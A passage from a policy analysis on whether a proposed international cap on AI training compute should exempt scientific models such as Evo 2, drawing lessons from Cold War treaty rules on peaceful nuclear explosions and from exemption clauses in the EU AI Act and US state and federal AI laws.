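| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 290 | $1 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 2,900 | $10 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80 years | 290,000 | $1 billion |

The first cost is MIRI's estimate, and the other two scale it up. A research institute with a large grant can spend a million dollars on a training run, so a cap of 10²⁴ would affect universities, hospitals and charities as well as AI companies. A cap of 10²⁷ would affect only organisations that can spend around a billion dollars on one run. Those organisations have the chips, since 290,000 is less than 2 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, according to the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

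### Which models each cap would stop

Evo 2 is the largest scientific model in the table below. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners trained it on DNA from all the main branches of life. It predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate the computation used to train Evo 2 and several other models.

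| Model | Trained on | Training FLOP | Caps that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Protein structures | about 1.5 × 10²² | None |
| Evo 1.5 | DNA of microbes and their viruses | 2.0 × 10²² | None |
| GraphCast | Weather records | at most 2.1 × 10²² | None |
| Evo 2, small version | DNA | 1.0 × 10²³ | None |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 6.0 × 10²³ | None |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
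| Evo 2, full version | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B | General text | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 | General text | 3.28 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General text | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |

A few of these figures are less direct. The figure for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is derived from Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which reports that Evo 2 used about 150 times as much computation as AlphaFold. The figures for Evo 1.5 and the small Evo 2 come from multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens by six. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam and colleagues (2023) report that they trained GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. The table's figure is based on the assumption that those chips ran at full speed throughout.

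A cap of 10²⁴ would have stopped only two of the specialised models, neither of which exceeds it by much. ESM3 is 7 per cent over, so a slightly shorter run would have complied. The full Evo 2 used 2.25 times the cap. Its developers could have complied by training the same 40-billion-parameter model on 4.1 trillion DNA letters instead of 9.3 trillion, though presumably with worse results. They did find that the full version outperformed the small one on some tasks; for example, it was more sensitive to deletions in the genes for certain small RNA molecules.

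The same cap would also cover some small general-purpose models. Qwen3-8B can run on a good laptop, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to figures in *UberWeb* (2026). The version with half as many parameters falls just below that.

All the specialised models in the table would fall below a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, but their successors might not. Epoch AI finds that the training computation of the largest protein and DNA language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Evo 2 in February 2025, the largest biology model would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP in the spring of 2026 and would pass 10²⁷ in late 2029. Epoch's range for the growth rate, from two to six times a year, puts the second date between 2028 and 2033. More narrowly specialised biology models, such as AlphaFold, use about a tenth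 as much computation, and that amount has grown only 2.2-fold a year.

Growth could also slow for lack of data. The number of entries in GenBank, a large public store of DNA sequences, grew by 31 per cent between 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Computation has grown far faster. A developer can use more computation on the same data by training a larger model or repeating the data, but the gains will probably shrink.

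Which models a cap would stop also depends on how the agreement counts FLOP. Under Aguirre's rules, a model's total includes the training of any larger model that produced its training data. If a hospital used a large language model to write practice cases for a small diagnostic model, the diagnostic model's total would include the large model's entire total and could exceed the cap even if its own training took only a few days.

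The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose could block a scientific model even below the cap, because runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. The small version of Evo 2, for example, used only about a tenth of the permitted computation, but officials would first have had to add its new architecture to the list. Some scientific developers might therefore need an exemption from the rules on methods rather than from the cap.

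### A hurricane model and a proof about fluids

Two recent successes show how much the meaning of a "science" exemption can vary. Google DeepMind's specialised hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's "AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots" (November 2026). An extra day of reliable warning can save lives by giving people longer to get out of a storm's way.

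An exemption for this work would have to cover a single model with one use, trained on weather data. DeepMind would probably not need it, because the hurricane model could use more than 40 times as much computation as GraphCast and still fit under the lowest proposed cap.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. According to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. An agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a long series of steps on its own. OpenAI's agents presumably ran on a general-purpose model, since the company mainly builds those.

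A training cap would not have limited those 88 hours, because running a finished model is not a training run. Aguirre proposes a separate limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast anyone may run AI. Even if each of the 10,000 agents had kept an H100 fully busy, together they would have used about a tenth of that.

The cap would apply to training the model behind the agents. If that training run exceeded the cap, a "science" exemption would have to cover a general-purpose model before anyone knew what it would discover. The same model might write commercial software, look for security flaws or help to design its successor. MIRI is especially worried about AI that can do AI research, and a model that can work through a long proof has many of the abilities that research requires. An exemption broad enough to allow the next such result would allow much of what the cap is supposed to prevent.

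A specialised model is easier to exempt but isn't necessarily safe. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied more scrutiny to biology, setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data so that the model would be of little use for designing human viruses. It performed poorly on such viruses in their tests, but they warn that further training might undo the precaution. A regulator would have to weigh that danger against the medical benefit, a problem that a weather model doesn't raise.

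### What medicine and research could lose

The best argument for exemptions comes from medicine. Genetic tests often turn up variants that nobody has classified, leaving doctors unable to tell patients whether they are at risk. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to build a classifier that outperformed earlier methods on variants of BRCA1, a gene in which harmful mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. Evo 2 can also score many other kinds of mutation without special training for each.

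Larger models seem to perform better in biology. xTrimo, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, beats smaller models on most benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. If the trend continues, the next useful biology model will be larger than Evo 2, and a cap of 10²⁴ would rule it out.

The length of the ban also matters, and Scher and colleagues expect that theirs might have to last for decades. Delaying a better biology model by a year would matter little, since most medical research is slow anyway. Over 20 years, patients could miss out on treatments that would have saved many lives, even though their diseases have nothing to do with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues evidently recognize this problem, since their draft allows exemptions above the cap for activities such as medical technology.

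Exemptions could also make a cap easier to adopt. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to join an agreement if inspectors can let permitted work continue instead of shutting down whole facilities, and exemptions may have the same effect. Hospitals, universities and patient groups would oppose a cap that stopped cancer research, and AI companies could let those groups argue the companies' case. This is a guess about politics that no government has yet tested.

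### What existing models, smaller runs or a higher cap could supply

Supporters of a strict cap can reply that much of this benefit would remain without an exemption, because the alternatives in biology are quite good.

Existing models would remain in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download one of them, Evo 2, along with its code and training data. Laboratories could also fine-tune it for new tasks. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that this second stage of training usually needs only a small set of labelled examples. The proposed limit for fine-tuning is 10²³ FLOP, about 4 per cent of the compute used to train Evo 2 originally, which should be plenty for most medical uses.

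This reply applies to mathematics too. If a cap took effect tomorrow, OpenAI could presumably still use the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem to work on others. An exemption would add only what a larger model could discover. That might be a great deal, given how quickly AI has advanced, but nobody can estimate it in advance.

Smaller training runs can also produce useful science. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes new, working genes designed with Evo 1.5, whose training used about a fiftieth of the computation that the lowest cap would allow. *Beyond the Black Box* compared tools for judging genetic variants on 39 variants of ACVRL1, a gene involved in a hereditary disorder of the blood vessels. Each tool's score was the chance that it would rank a harmful variant above a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The small version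 of Evo 2 scored 0.71, lower than more specialised predictors such as AlphaMissense, which DeepMind adapted from AlphaFold and which scored 0.94.

That comparison is weak evidence because it covers one gene, includes only 11 harmless variants, and leaves out the full version of Evo 2. But it does suggest that a tool built for a specific task can outperform a broader model, so a developer who asks to exceed the cap should have to show that a smaller, more specialised model would not be enough.

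Governments could instead raise the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP. Biologists could then train a model four times the size of Evo 2, and no official would have to decide what counts as science. The higher cap would also be easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month but would need almost ten months to exceed 10²⁵.

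But the higher cap would apply to general-purpose models too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, raising the cap tenfold would give every developer the equivalent of about two years of progress at once. Exempting two or three biology runs would be a much smaller concession, provided the exemption stayed that narrow.

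A higher cap might not remove the need for exemptions for long either. If algorithms keep improving, regulators will have to lower the cap to hold the risk steady, which the proposals by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues would both allow. After just over six years of improvement at the same rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP produces today. Biologists who needed no exemption at first could then need one, because the cap would fall as their own models grew.

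## Defining a peaceful explosion when the device could be a weapon

Exempting two or three biology runs would be a small concession only if the wording excluded every other run. Such wording was hard to write for nuclear explosions because a device that can dig a canal is also a bomb. When the White House (1976) presented the PNE Treaty, it said that after some 25 years of design and testing, peaceful and military nuclear explosives "remain indistinguishable". The Soviet government also signed the treaty, which rests on the same premise.

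If a device for peaceful explosions can't be distinguished from a weapon, the definition of a peaceful explosion can be based on the government's intention or on facts that outsiders can observe. Under the first approach, an explosion is peaceful if the government sets it off for a peaceful purpose. Under the second, it depends on facts such as where the explosion takes place, how large it is and whether debris crosses a border. The American and Soviet negotiators came to rely mostly on observable facts, while India, Argentina and Brazil all relied on intention for a time.

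### What a civil explosion teaches weapon designers

The first thing any government learns from a nuclear explosion is whether its device works, and it learns this under a gas field just as it would under a test range. For a country that has never tested a device, this is the most valuable result. The yield also shows how efficiently the design uses its plutonium or uranium.

An experienced laboratory wants more detail, which it can get with extra instruments and no change to the device. Instruments beside the device can send signals up a cable in the instant before the explosion destroys them, showing how fast the reaction grew. Engineers can later drill into the cavity and analyse the melted rock, whose radioactive products show how much of the energy came from fission and how much from fusion. Equipment placed nearby shows how well a warhead would withstand radiation.

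Civil engineers also asked for features that interest weapon designers. They wanted low-fission explosives for digging and slim ones for gas wells. At a June 1960 meeting, the American defense secretary, Thomas Gates, said that Plowshare would use "very sophisticated types of nuclear weapons", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

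### Proposals to open the device

By the 1960 meeting, American officials were preparing to let inspectors look inside a device, which Teller had called the only sure check. The test-ban talks in Geneva had run into trouble over how to detect underground tests, and the United States wanted to set off nuclear explosions to study the problem. To reassure the Soviets that these were not weapon tests, the officials discussed asking Congress to relax the Atomic Energy Act so that Soviet and British representatives could inspect the inside of the devices.

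Gates and McCone, the AEC chairman, were willing to open these "black boxes" for the seismic research, but they feared setting a precedent for Plowshare. McCone cited the "Ditch-digger", an explosive planned for digging canals that was so advanced that the United States could perhaps not show its interior even to the British. He called it ridiculous that the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, also wanted the blueprints and samples of the materials.

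Tsarapkin's demand had some logic, though. An inspector who only looks at the parts cannot be certain what they are made of or how they work together. With samples and blueprints, the inspector could be much surer, but could also copy the design. Civil engineering projects such as canals made this problem worse because they called for the newest designs, which a government is least willing to show, rather than old, well-known ones.

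The Western powers nevertheless widened their offer in 1961. In *Statement by the Prime Minister*, Australia's prime minister, Menzies, listed among their concessions that the American government would ask Congress for authority to let Soviet inspectors examine the internal mechanism of devices for both seismic research and peaceful uses. The Americans and British followed with a complete draft treaty on 18 April.

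That summer the United States was preparing tunnels in Nevada for seismic research and peaceful explosions, and trying to negotiate safeguards to show that this work was unrelated to weapons development. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that American negotiators even offered to let Soviet or neutral experts examine the test sites if the Soviet Union would do the same. Soviet officials rejected this as impractical. On 1 September the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and the conference collapsed.

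### How the exemption dropped out of the 1963 treaty

When negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, they soon agreed that the treaty would not cover underground explosions. The American and British delegates brought a draft from August 1962 with an exemption for peaceful explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The exemption would allow an explosion if all three original parties agreed to it or if it followed rules set out in an annex. Jacobson and Stein report that the annex was only partly worked out, and that American officials were still unsure how much disclosure to demand and accept.

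The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected the day after the talks opened. He argued that the treaty already had one gap because it allowed underground explosions, and that a second would make it worth less to the public. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, replied that the unanimity rule would protect anyone worried about peaceful explosions, and suggested he might give up the annex if Gromyko accepted that rule. Gromyko refused, Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*. He thought the clause itself was harmful, so a veto over each explosion did not interest him.

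At the same meeting, the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, pointed out that the Soviet draft also had a flaw. It banned only tests of nuclear weapons, so a government could have exploded a device in the atmosphere, called it peaceful and complied with the treaty. If the negotiators had deleted the exemption but kept the Soviet wording, they would have created a much larger exemption. Harriman asked for language that covered all nuclear explosions, and the final text bans any weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments. The same words also broaden the ban on helping other countries to test.

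The Americans meanwhile used the exemption to bargain for a clause on withdrawal from the treaty, which they needed to get the treaty through the Senate. On 17 July Gromyko proposed deleting both clauses. The exemption was by then the only disputed point in the treaty's first article, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. Washington had already approved giving up the exemption in return for the withdrawal clause. It then asked Harriman to try to save the unanimity route, which might win votes in Congress, but he explained in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had already tried and failed. On 19 July he told Gromyko that the United States would reluctantly drop the exemption if the Soviet side accepted the withdrawal clause with American changes, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*.

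Both governments were still interested in peaceful explosions. Khrushchev had just told Harriman about great new projects to build canals and reverse the flow of a river, and Harriman mentioned a possible new canal across Panama. The two sides agreed on 22 July that any party could later propose an amendment to allow such work, though nobody promised to accept one, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. To make amendments easier, they reduced the vote needed from two-thirds of the parties to a simple majority, which still had to include all three original parties. President Kennedy assured senators that September that he would seek international agreement once constructive uses in the atmosphere became possible, but no amendment to allow them followed.

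The Limited Test Ban Treaty therefore applies to nuclear explosions regardless of their purpose. Whether one is banned depends only on two observable facts: where it takes place and whether its debris crosses a border.

### Classification by place in the treaties of 1974 and 1976

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty made purpose matter again by exempting peaceful explosions, but its protocol used location to decide which explosions were exempt. Every underground explosion at a declared weapon test site counts as a weapon test, and every underground explosion elsewhere is exempt, according to the text in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. The two governments later added a new protocol to the PNE Treaty with a matching rule, as the U.S. Department of State text shows. Seismologists can locate an explosion from thousands of kilometres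 away, so each side could tell which treaty applied without asking the other about its purpose.

A rule based only on location would be easy to abuse, because a weapons laboratory could move its tests to a gas field. The 1976 treaty made this pointless in most cases by giving peaceful explosions the same 150-kiloton limit as weapons tests. Because the peaceful label no longer allowed a larger device, it mattered much less whether the label was true. A laboratory that wanted to test a 100-kiloton warhead could do so legally at its own test site, where it already had tunnels and instruments.

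The negotiators still had to address purpose, because a civil site could also host weapons work below the limit. The PNE Treaty allows only explosions that carry out a "peaceful application". In an Agreed Statement of 13 May 1976, fifteen days before the signing, the two governments listed two things that the term does not cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* reprints the statement.

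The statement excludes development testing of nuclear explosives from peaceful uses, even if engineers want the new explosive for digging a canal. Such a test may take place only at a weapon test site, where it counts as a weapon test. Without this exclusion, a government could have tested one design after another and claimed that the purpose was better excavation. The exclusion would have applied to more than half of the Plowshare tests. The exemption then covered only the use of devices already shown to work, from which designers would learn least.

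It also excludes facilities, instruments and procedures "related only to testing of nuclear weapons or their effects". Nobody could use a gas project to test how a warhead's electronics withstand radiation, for example. But the word "only" would still allow an instrument that measures the yield, because it is useful to gas engineers as well as weapon designers. American officials left out that word when they briefed their NATO allies before the signing, which made the exclusion sound stricter than it is. Their summary is in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*.

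A deeper weakness of the exclusion for development testing was that outsiders couldn't see whether a laboratory had fired a particular design before. The 1976 protocol barred observers from examining the inside of the canister that held the explosive, the design documents or the firing equipment. The negotiators had thus given up the only direct way to tell a new design from an old one, which was to open the device.

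Nordyke suspects, for example, that some Soviet salt-dome explosions were relocated weapon tests. They counted as peaceful under the rule about location because they took place away from the weapon test sites. If he is right, they were also what the Agreed Statement was meant to exclude, and no seismometer could have shown that they were weapon tests. They would have broken no treaty in force, since the PNE Treaty had not yet taken effect.

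### Why single explosions stayed below 150 kilotons

The equal limit of 150 kilotons was an obstacle to canal projects, since the explosions planned for Panama averaged more than three times that yield. According to the U.S. Department of State briefing, the negotiators tried hard to find a way to allow single explosions above the limit without giving either side weapon-related benefits that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty denied it. They found none, and the briefing stresses that allowing such explosions later would require an amendment.

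The briefing does not give a technical reason for the failure, but the rest of the bargain makes the reason fairly clear. Under the 1974 treaty, neither side could test a 300-kiloton weapon anywhere, so a single civil explosion of that size would have taught its designers something they could not legally learn any other way. Banning special instruments would not have solved this, because a government can measure the yield of its own explosion with ordinary seismometers. Even firing a proven design would have shown that old devices of that type still worked.

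Group explosions were easier to allow because each device still had to stay within 150 kilotons, so a designer learned nothing about larger weapons. A canal builder could have used many devices within that limit.

An equal limit also works only if some weapon tests are legal. If the limit for weapon tests is zero, every civil explosion gives its owner an advantage, however small the device. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library document, the American government acknowledged in 1976 that it did not yet know whether any arrangement for peaceful explosions could be consistent with a complete test ban. The two treaties that set an equal limit instead of a complete ban were still legally in force when *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* appeared in 2007.

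### India's peaceful explosion of 1974

India had meanwhile shown that a definition based on intention allowed a government to test a nuclear device and describe the test as peaceful. On 18 May 1974, less than seven weeks before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was signed, Indian scientists exploded a plutonium device underground at Pokhran, an army range in the Rajasthan desert. Officials gave the yield as 12 kilotons, though many outside estimates are lower. The government announced a peaceful nuclear explosion, said it was interested in uses such as mining and earth-moving, and denied any intention of making nuclear weapons.

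The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The United States had provided heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India had promised both countries to use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not specify whether an explosion could be peaceful. Both suppliers had told India before the test that they thought it could not. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian material for an explosive. India did not accept this reading, and could point out that the United States and the Soviet Union were running peaceful explosion programmes of their own.

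No test treaty prohibited India's explosion. India belonged to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but that treaty did not forbid contained underground explosions. India had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required it to renounce all nuclear explosive devices, whatever their purpose.

Canada suspended its nuclear assistance within days and ended cooperation for good in 1976. The United States reacted more mildly at first and kept supplying fuel for an Indian power station. But in 1978 Congress passed a law requiring countries that bought American reactors or fuel to accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, dismissed the peaceful label and said his country would not give in to nuclear blackmail.

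The most lasting response came from governments that exported nuclear technology, which began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their 1978 guidelines require a buyer to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive device. That wording closed the gap in the Canadian and American agreements, because a buyer can no longer argue about what "peaceful" means.

India never carried out the mining or earth-moving projects. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists behind the test, told an Indian news agency that the device had been a bomb and that the test was "not all that peaceful". The United Nations' *Implementation of the tenth preambular paragraph of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2000) notes that India exploded five more devices in May 1998 and announced them as nuclear tests.

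Ramanna's remark is strong evidence about the device, but it does not prove that the government was lying in 1974. India waited 24 years before testing again, and its leaders may not have decided at first whether they wanted an arsenal. Even a government that sincerely intends a peaceful explosion can change its mind later, and by then it already knows how to build the device. Under the American and Soviet rules of 1976, India's intent would not have mattered. Pokhran was the first firing of a new design, so it would have counted as a development test and therefore as a weapon test.

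### Argentina, Brazil and the Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature in 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, contains both kinds of definition and does not make clear which one applies. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to warlike use. Article 18 allows peaceful explosions, even with devices similar to those in nuclear weapons, if they comply with the rest of the treaty, including Article 5.

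Brazil and Argentina read Article 18 as a right to build and explode their own devices for peaceful purposes. The United States and several other governments read Article 18 together with Article 5. They argued that Article 5 covers all nuclear explosives, since any of them could serve as a weapon, and that Article 18 will have no effect until somebody invents one that could not. Both readings fit the text because the drafters had settled the disagreement by including both positions, so a government determined to build an explosive could cite the treaty in its favour.

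For more than twenty years the two countries kept this option open while running nuclear programmes that were partly secret and closed to international inspectors, but neither exploded a device. The end of military rule in both countries helped them trust each other. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil ceremonially closed a deep shaft at the Cachimbo air base, which the military had apparently dug for nuclear explosions. That month he told the United Nations General Assembly that Brazil was giving up all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

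The two governments made the renunciation binding in an agreement signed at Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991, which also set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. They brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for themselves in 1994. The Guadalajara agreement bans all nuclear explosive devices as long as peaceful and military ones cannot be technically distinguished. Brazil and Argentina thus kept the principle that peaceful explosions might be acceptable, but they could no longer justify one just by declaring peaceful intentions.

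## Defining an exempt training run: by purpose, field, developer, method or ability

The nuclear negotiators relied on facts such as place and size because no one could tell a device's purpose from the device itself. People drafting an exemption from a training cap have more options. They can define an exempt run by its purpose, scientific field, developer, training method or the abilities of the finished model.

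| Basis | Sample clause | What an inspector would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A developer may exceed the cap to train a model solely for scientific research. | Plans, contracts and every later use of the model |
| Field | A developer may exceed the cap if the training data consist only of weather records or protein structures. | The data, and any existing model that the run starts from |
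| Developer | An accredited university may exceed the cap for academic research. | Accreditation, agreements with companies, and who holds the model |
| Method | A developer may exceed the cap if it uses only techniques on an approved list. | The training code and settings |
| Ability | A developer may exceed the cap if the model cannot write software or do AI research. | The finished model, with permission to train it further before testing |

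No law caps training yet, so the exemptions in existing law only free developers from duties such as testing and reporting. Developers would have much more reason to exploit the same wording if it allowed a training run that would otherwise be illegal.

### Purpose: research and military use in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one.

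The word "sole" keeps the exemption narrow, so a chatbot that chemists use along with everyone else does not qualify. The Act's introductory notes, which the AI Act Explorer reprints, confirm that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when researchers use them. But "sole" would also exclude some of the models with the best case for exceeding a cap. A hospital that trains a model to classify genetic variants wants to use it for patient care as well as research, and a weather service wants to use its model to issue forecasts.

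The exemption is also too broad because it doesn't specify which sciences count. An AI company could present a very large training run as a computer science experiment on how models improve with size. The company might be sincere, since large runs do teach developers this, but it would still end up with the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

The Act also leaves out most research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into use. Its definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. These exceptions make sense in a law about products, but in a training cap they would exempt every run, because training always comes before release.

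A separate exclusion covers military, defence and national security uses, whoever carries them out. Even an AI system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when an army uses it, with or without modification, according to the introductory note that DATUREX reprints. The EU had little choice, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. In an international training cap, the same exclusion would exempt the runs that other governments fear most. The nuclear test treaties instead limited weapon tests and made exceptions for civil work.

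### Field: weather models, chess programs and DNA

An exemption by field depends on what goes into a model and what comes out, both of which an outsider can examine. The best official attempt to draw such a line is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. They treat a model as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

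- its training used more than 10²³ FLOP; and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose language because a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Under its exceptions, a model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually versatile model can count even if it fails them.

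The guidelines work through several examples, most of them specialised models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as the lowest proposed cap.

| Model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text? | Why it is not general-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weather or other physical systems | No | Wrong kind of output, and narrow |
| Chess or video games | No | Wrong kind of output, and narrow |
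| Turning speech into text | Yes | Narrow, despite its output |
| Generating music with lyrics | Yes | Narrow, despite its output |
| Sharpening or repairing images | Yes, in the Commission's view | Narrow, despite its output |

An inspector could recognise the weather model from its output alone. The transcription model is harder to recognise because it produces text, as a chatbot does, so somebody has to test whether it can do anything else. An exemption that covered only models recognisable from their output would therefore be much easier to apply, and it would include AlphaFold, GraphCast and Evo 2, none of which generates language.

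The Commission also spared small academic models without a research clause. It had proposed a lower threshold during its public consultation, but its examples of models below 10²³ FLOP were ones that universities and research charities had trained only for research. The Commission decided that the Act should not cover this kind of model and raised the threshold.

New York and California have put a similar idea into the main definition in their AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the largest AI models, applies to "foundation models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the developer must have trained the model on a broad data set, designed it for "generality of output", and made it adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. California's law on frontier AI sets the same three requirements, according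 to the text on Counsel Stack. A weather model doesn't meet all three, so it falls outside the definition at any size.

A large DNA model is harder to classify. Evo 2's training data would seem broad to a biologist but narrow to a chatbot developer. Biologists can adapt the model to many tasks, but all of them concern DNA or what it encodes. The definition gives no measure of breadth. The developer of a successor trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could escape the law by arguing successfully that the model fails any one of the definition's three parts. The words "designed for" also make the developer's intention relevant again, since it could say that it designed the model for biology and that any other ability was an accident.

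A clause also should not exempt "science" as a whole, because some fields call for more scrutiny. That is why President Biden's order, revoked in January 2025, had a lower reporting threshold for biology models. If a clause instead lists the exempt kinds of data, such as weather records and protein structures, a regulator can leave out viral genomes, but new fields are not exempt until someone adds them.

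### Developer: the exemption for New York's universities

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions.

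This exemption is the simplest to apply because accreditation is easy to check, but some of its limits are odd. A university in neighbouring New Jersey does not qualify, and neither would the Arc Institute, the independent research organisation behind Evo 2. The exempt research must also be "regarding artificial intelligence models". Read literally, that phrase describes a biologist who uses a model to study proteins less well than a computer scientist who studies how to make models more capable, though the computer scientist's project would be more worrying under a training cap.

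A bigger problem is what happens to the model afterwards. According to the New York State Senate's text of the bill introduced in 2025, if a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the new owner would take on the law's duties. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* reports that the clause was still there when the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. But the clause would not have applied if a university licensed its model to a company, or sold it but kept a few rights.

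The final definitions have no such clause. They define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a company that bought a finished model from a university would apparently not become one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law also dropped the bill's coverage of smaller models distilled from large ones. A company could therefore distill an exempt university model into a smaller one of its own, which would also fall outside the law.

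This matters little at New York's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run that size costs around $100 million at the prices used earlier for proposed caps, which is beyond almost any university's budget. But many universities could afford a run just above a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and some companies would gladly fund one in exchange for the model.

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, instead sorts developers by revenue and spending. Six members of the House, three from each party, sponsored it, and it went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the three-part definition of a foundation model, but its definitions don't exempt universities or scientific research. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For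 a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Auditors can check spending more reliably than purpose, and no university comes near those amounts. Spending is a reasonable test of who can afford to write safety reports, but it would be a poor basis for exempting anyone from a cap, because a model trained on a small budget can be just as dangerous. The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That suits a reporting law meant to spare small developers, but a training cap has to come down as algorithms improve.

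The definitions of catastrophic risk in the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion by developer could have much the same effect as the EU's military exclusion.

### Method: a list of approved techniques

Scher and colleagues propose a list of approved methods for medium-sized runs below the cap, so whether such a run is permitted depends on how the developer does the training. If an inspector found a new algorithm in one of these runs, it would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

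The list exists because a cap on FLOP does not limit what a developer can get from each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of ordinary progress. If developers could test new designs just below the cap, another invention of that size might make the cap far too high before anyone noticed.

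An inspector can apply the list by checking whether the developer's code uses a listed technique, without having to ask what the run is for. Somebody would have to rule on borderline cases, such as a small change to a listed network design.

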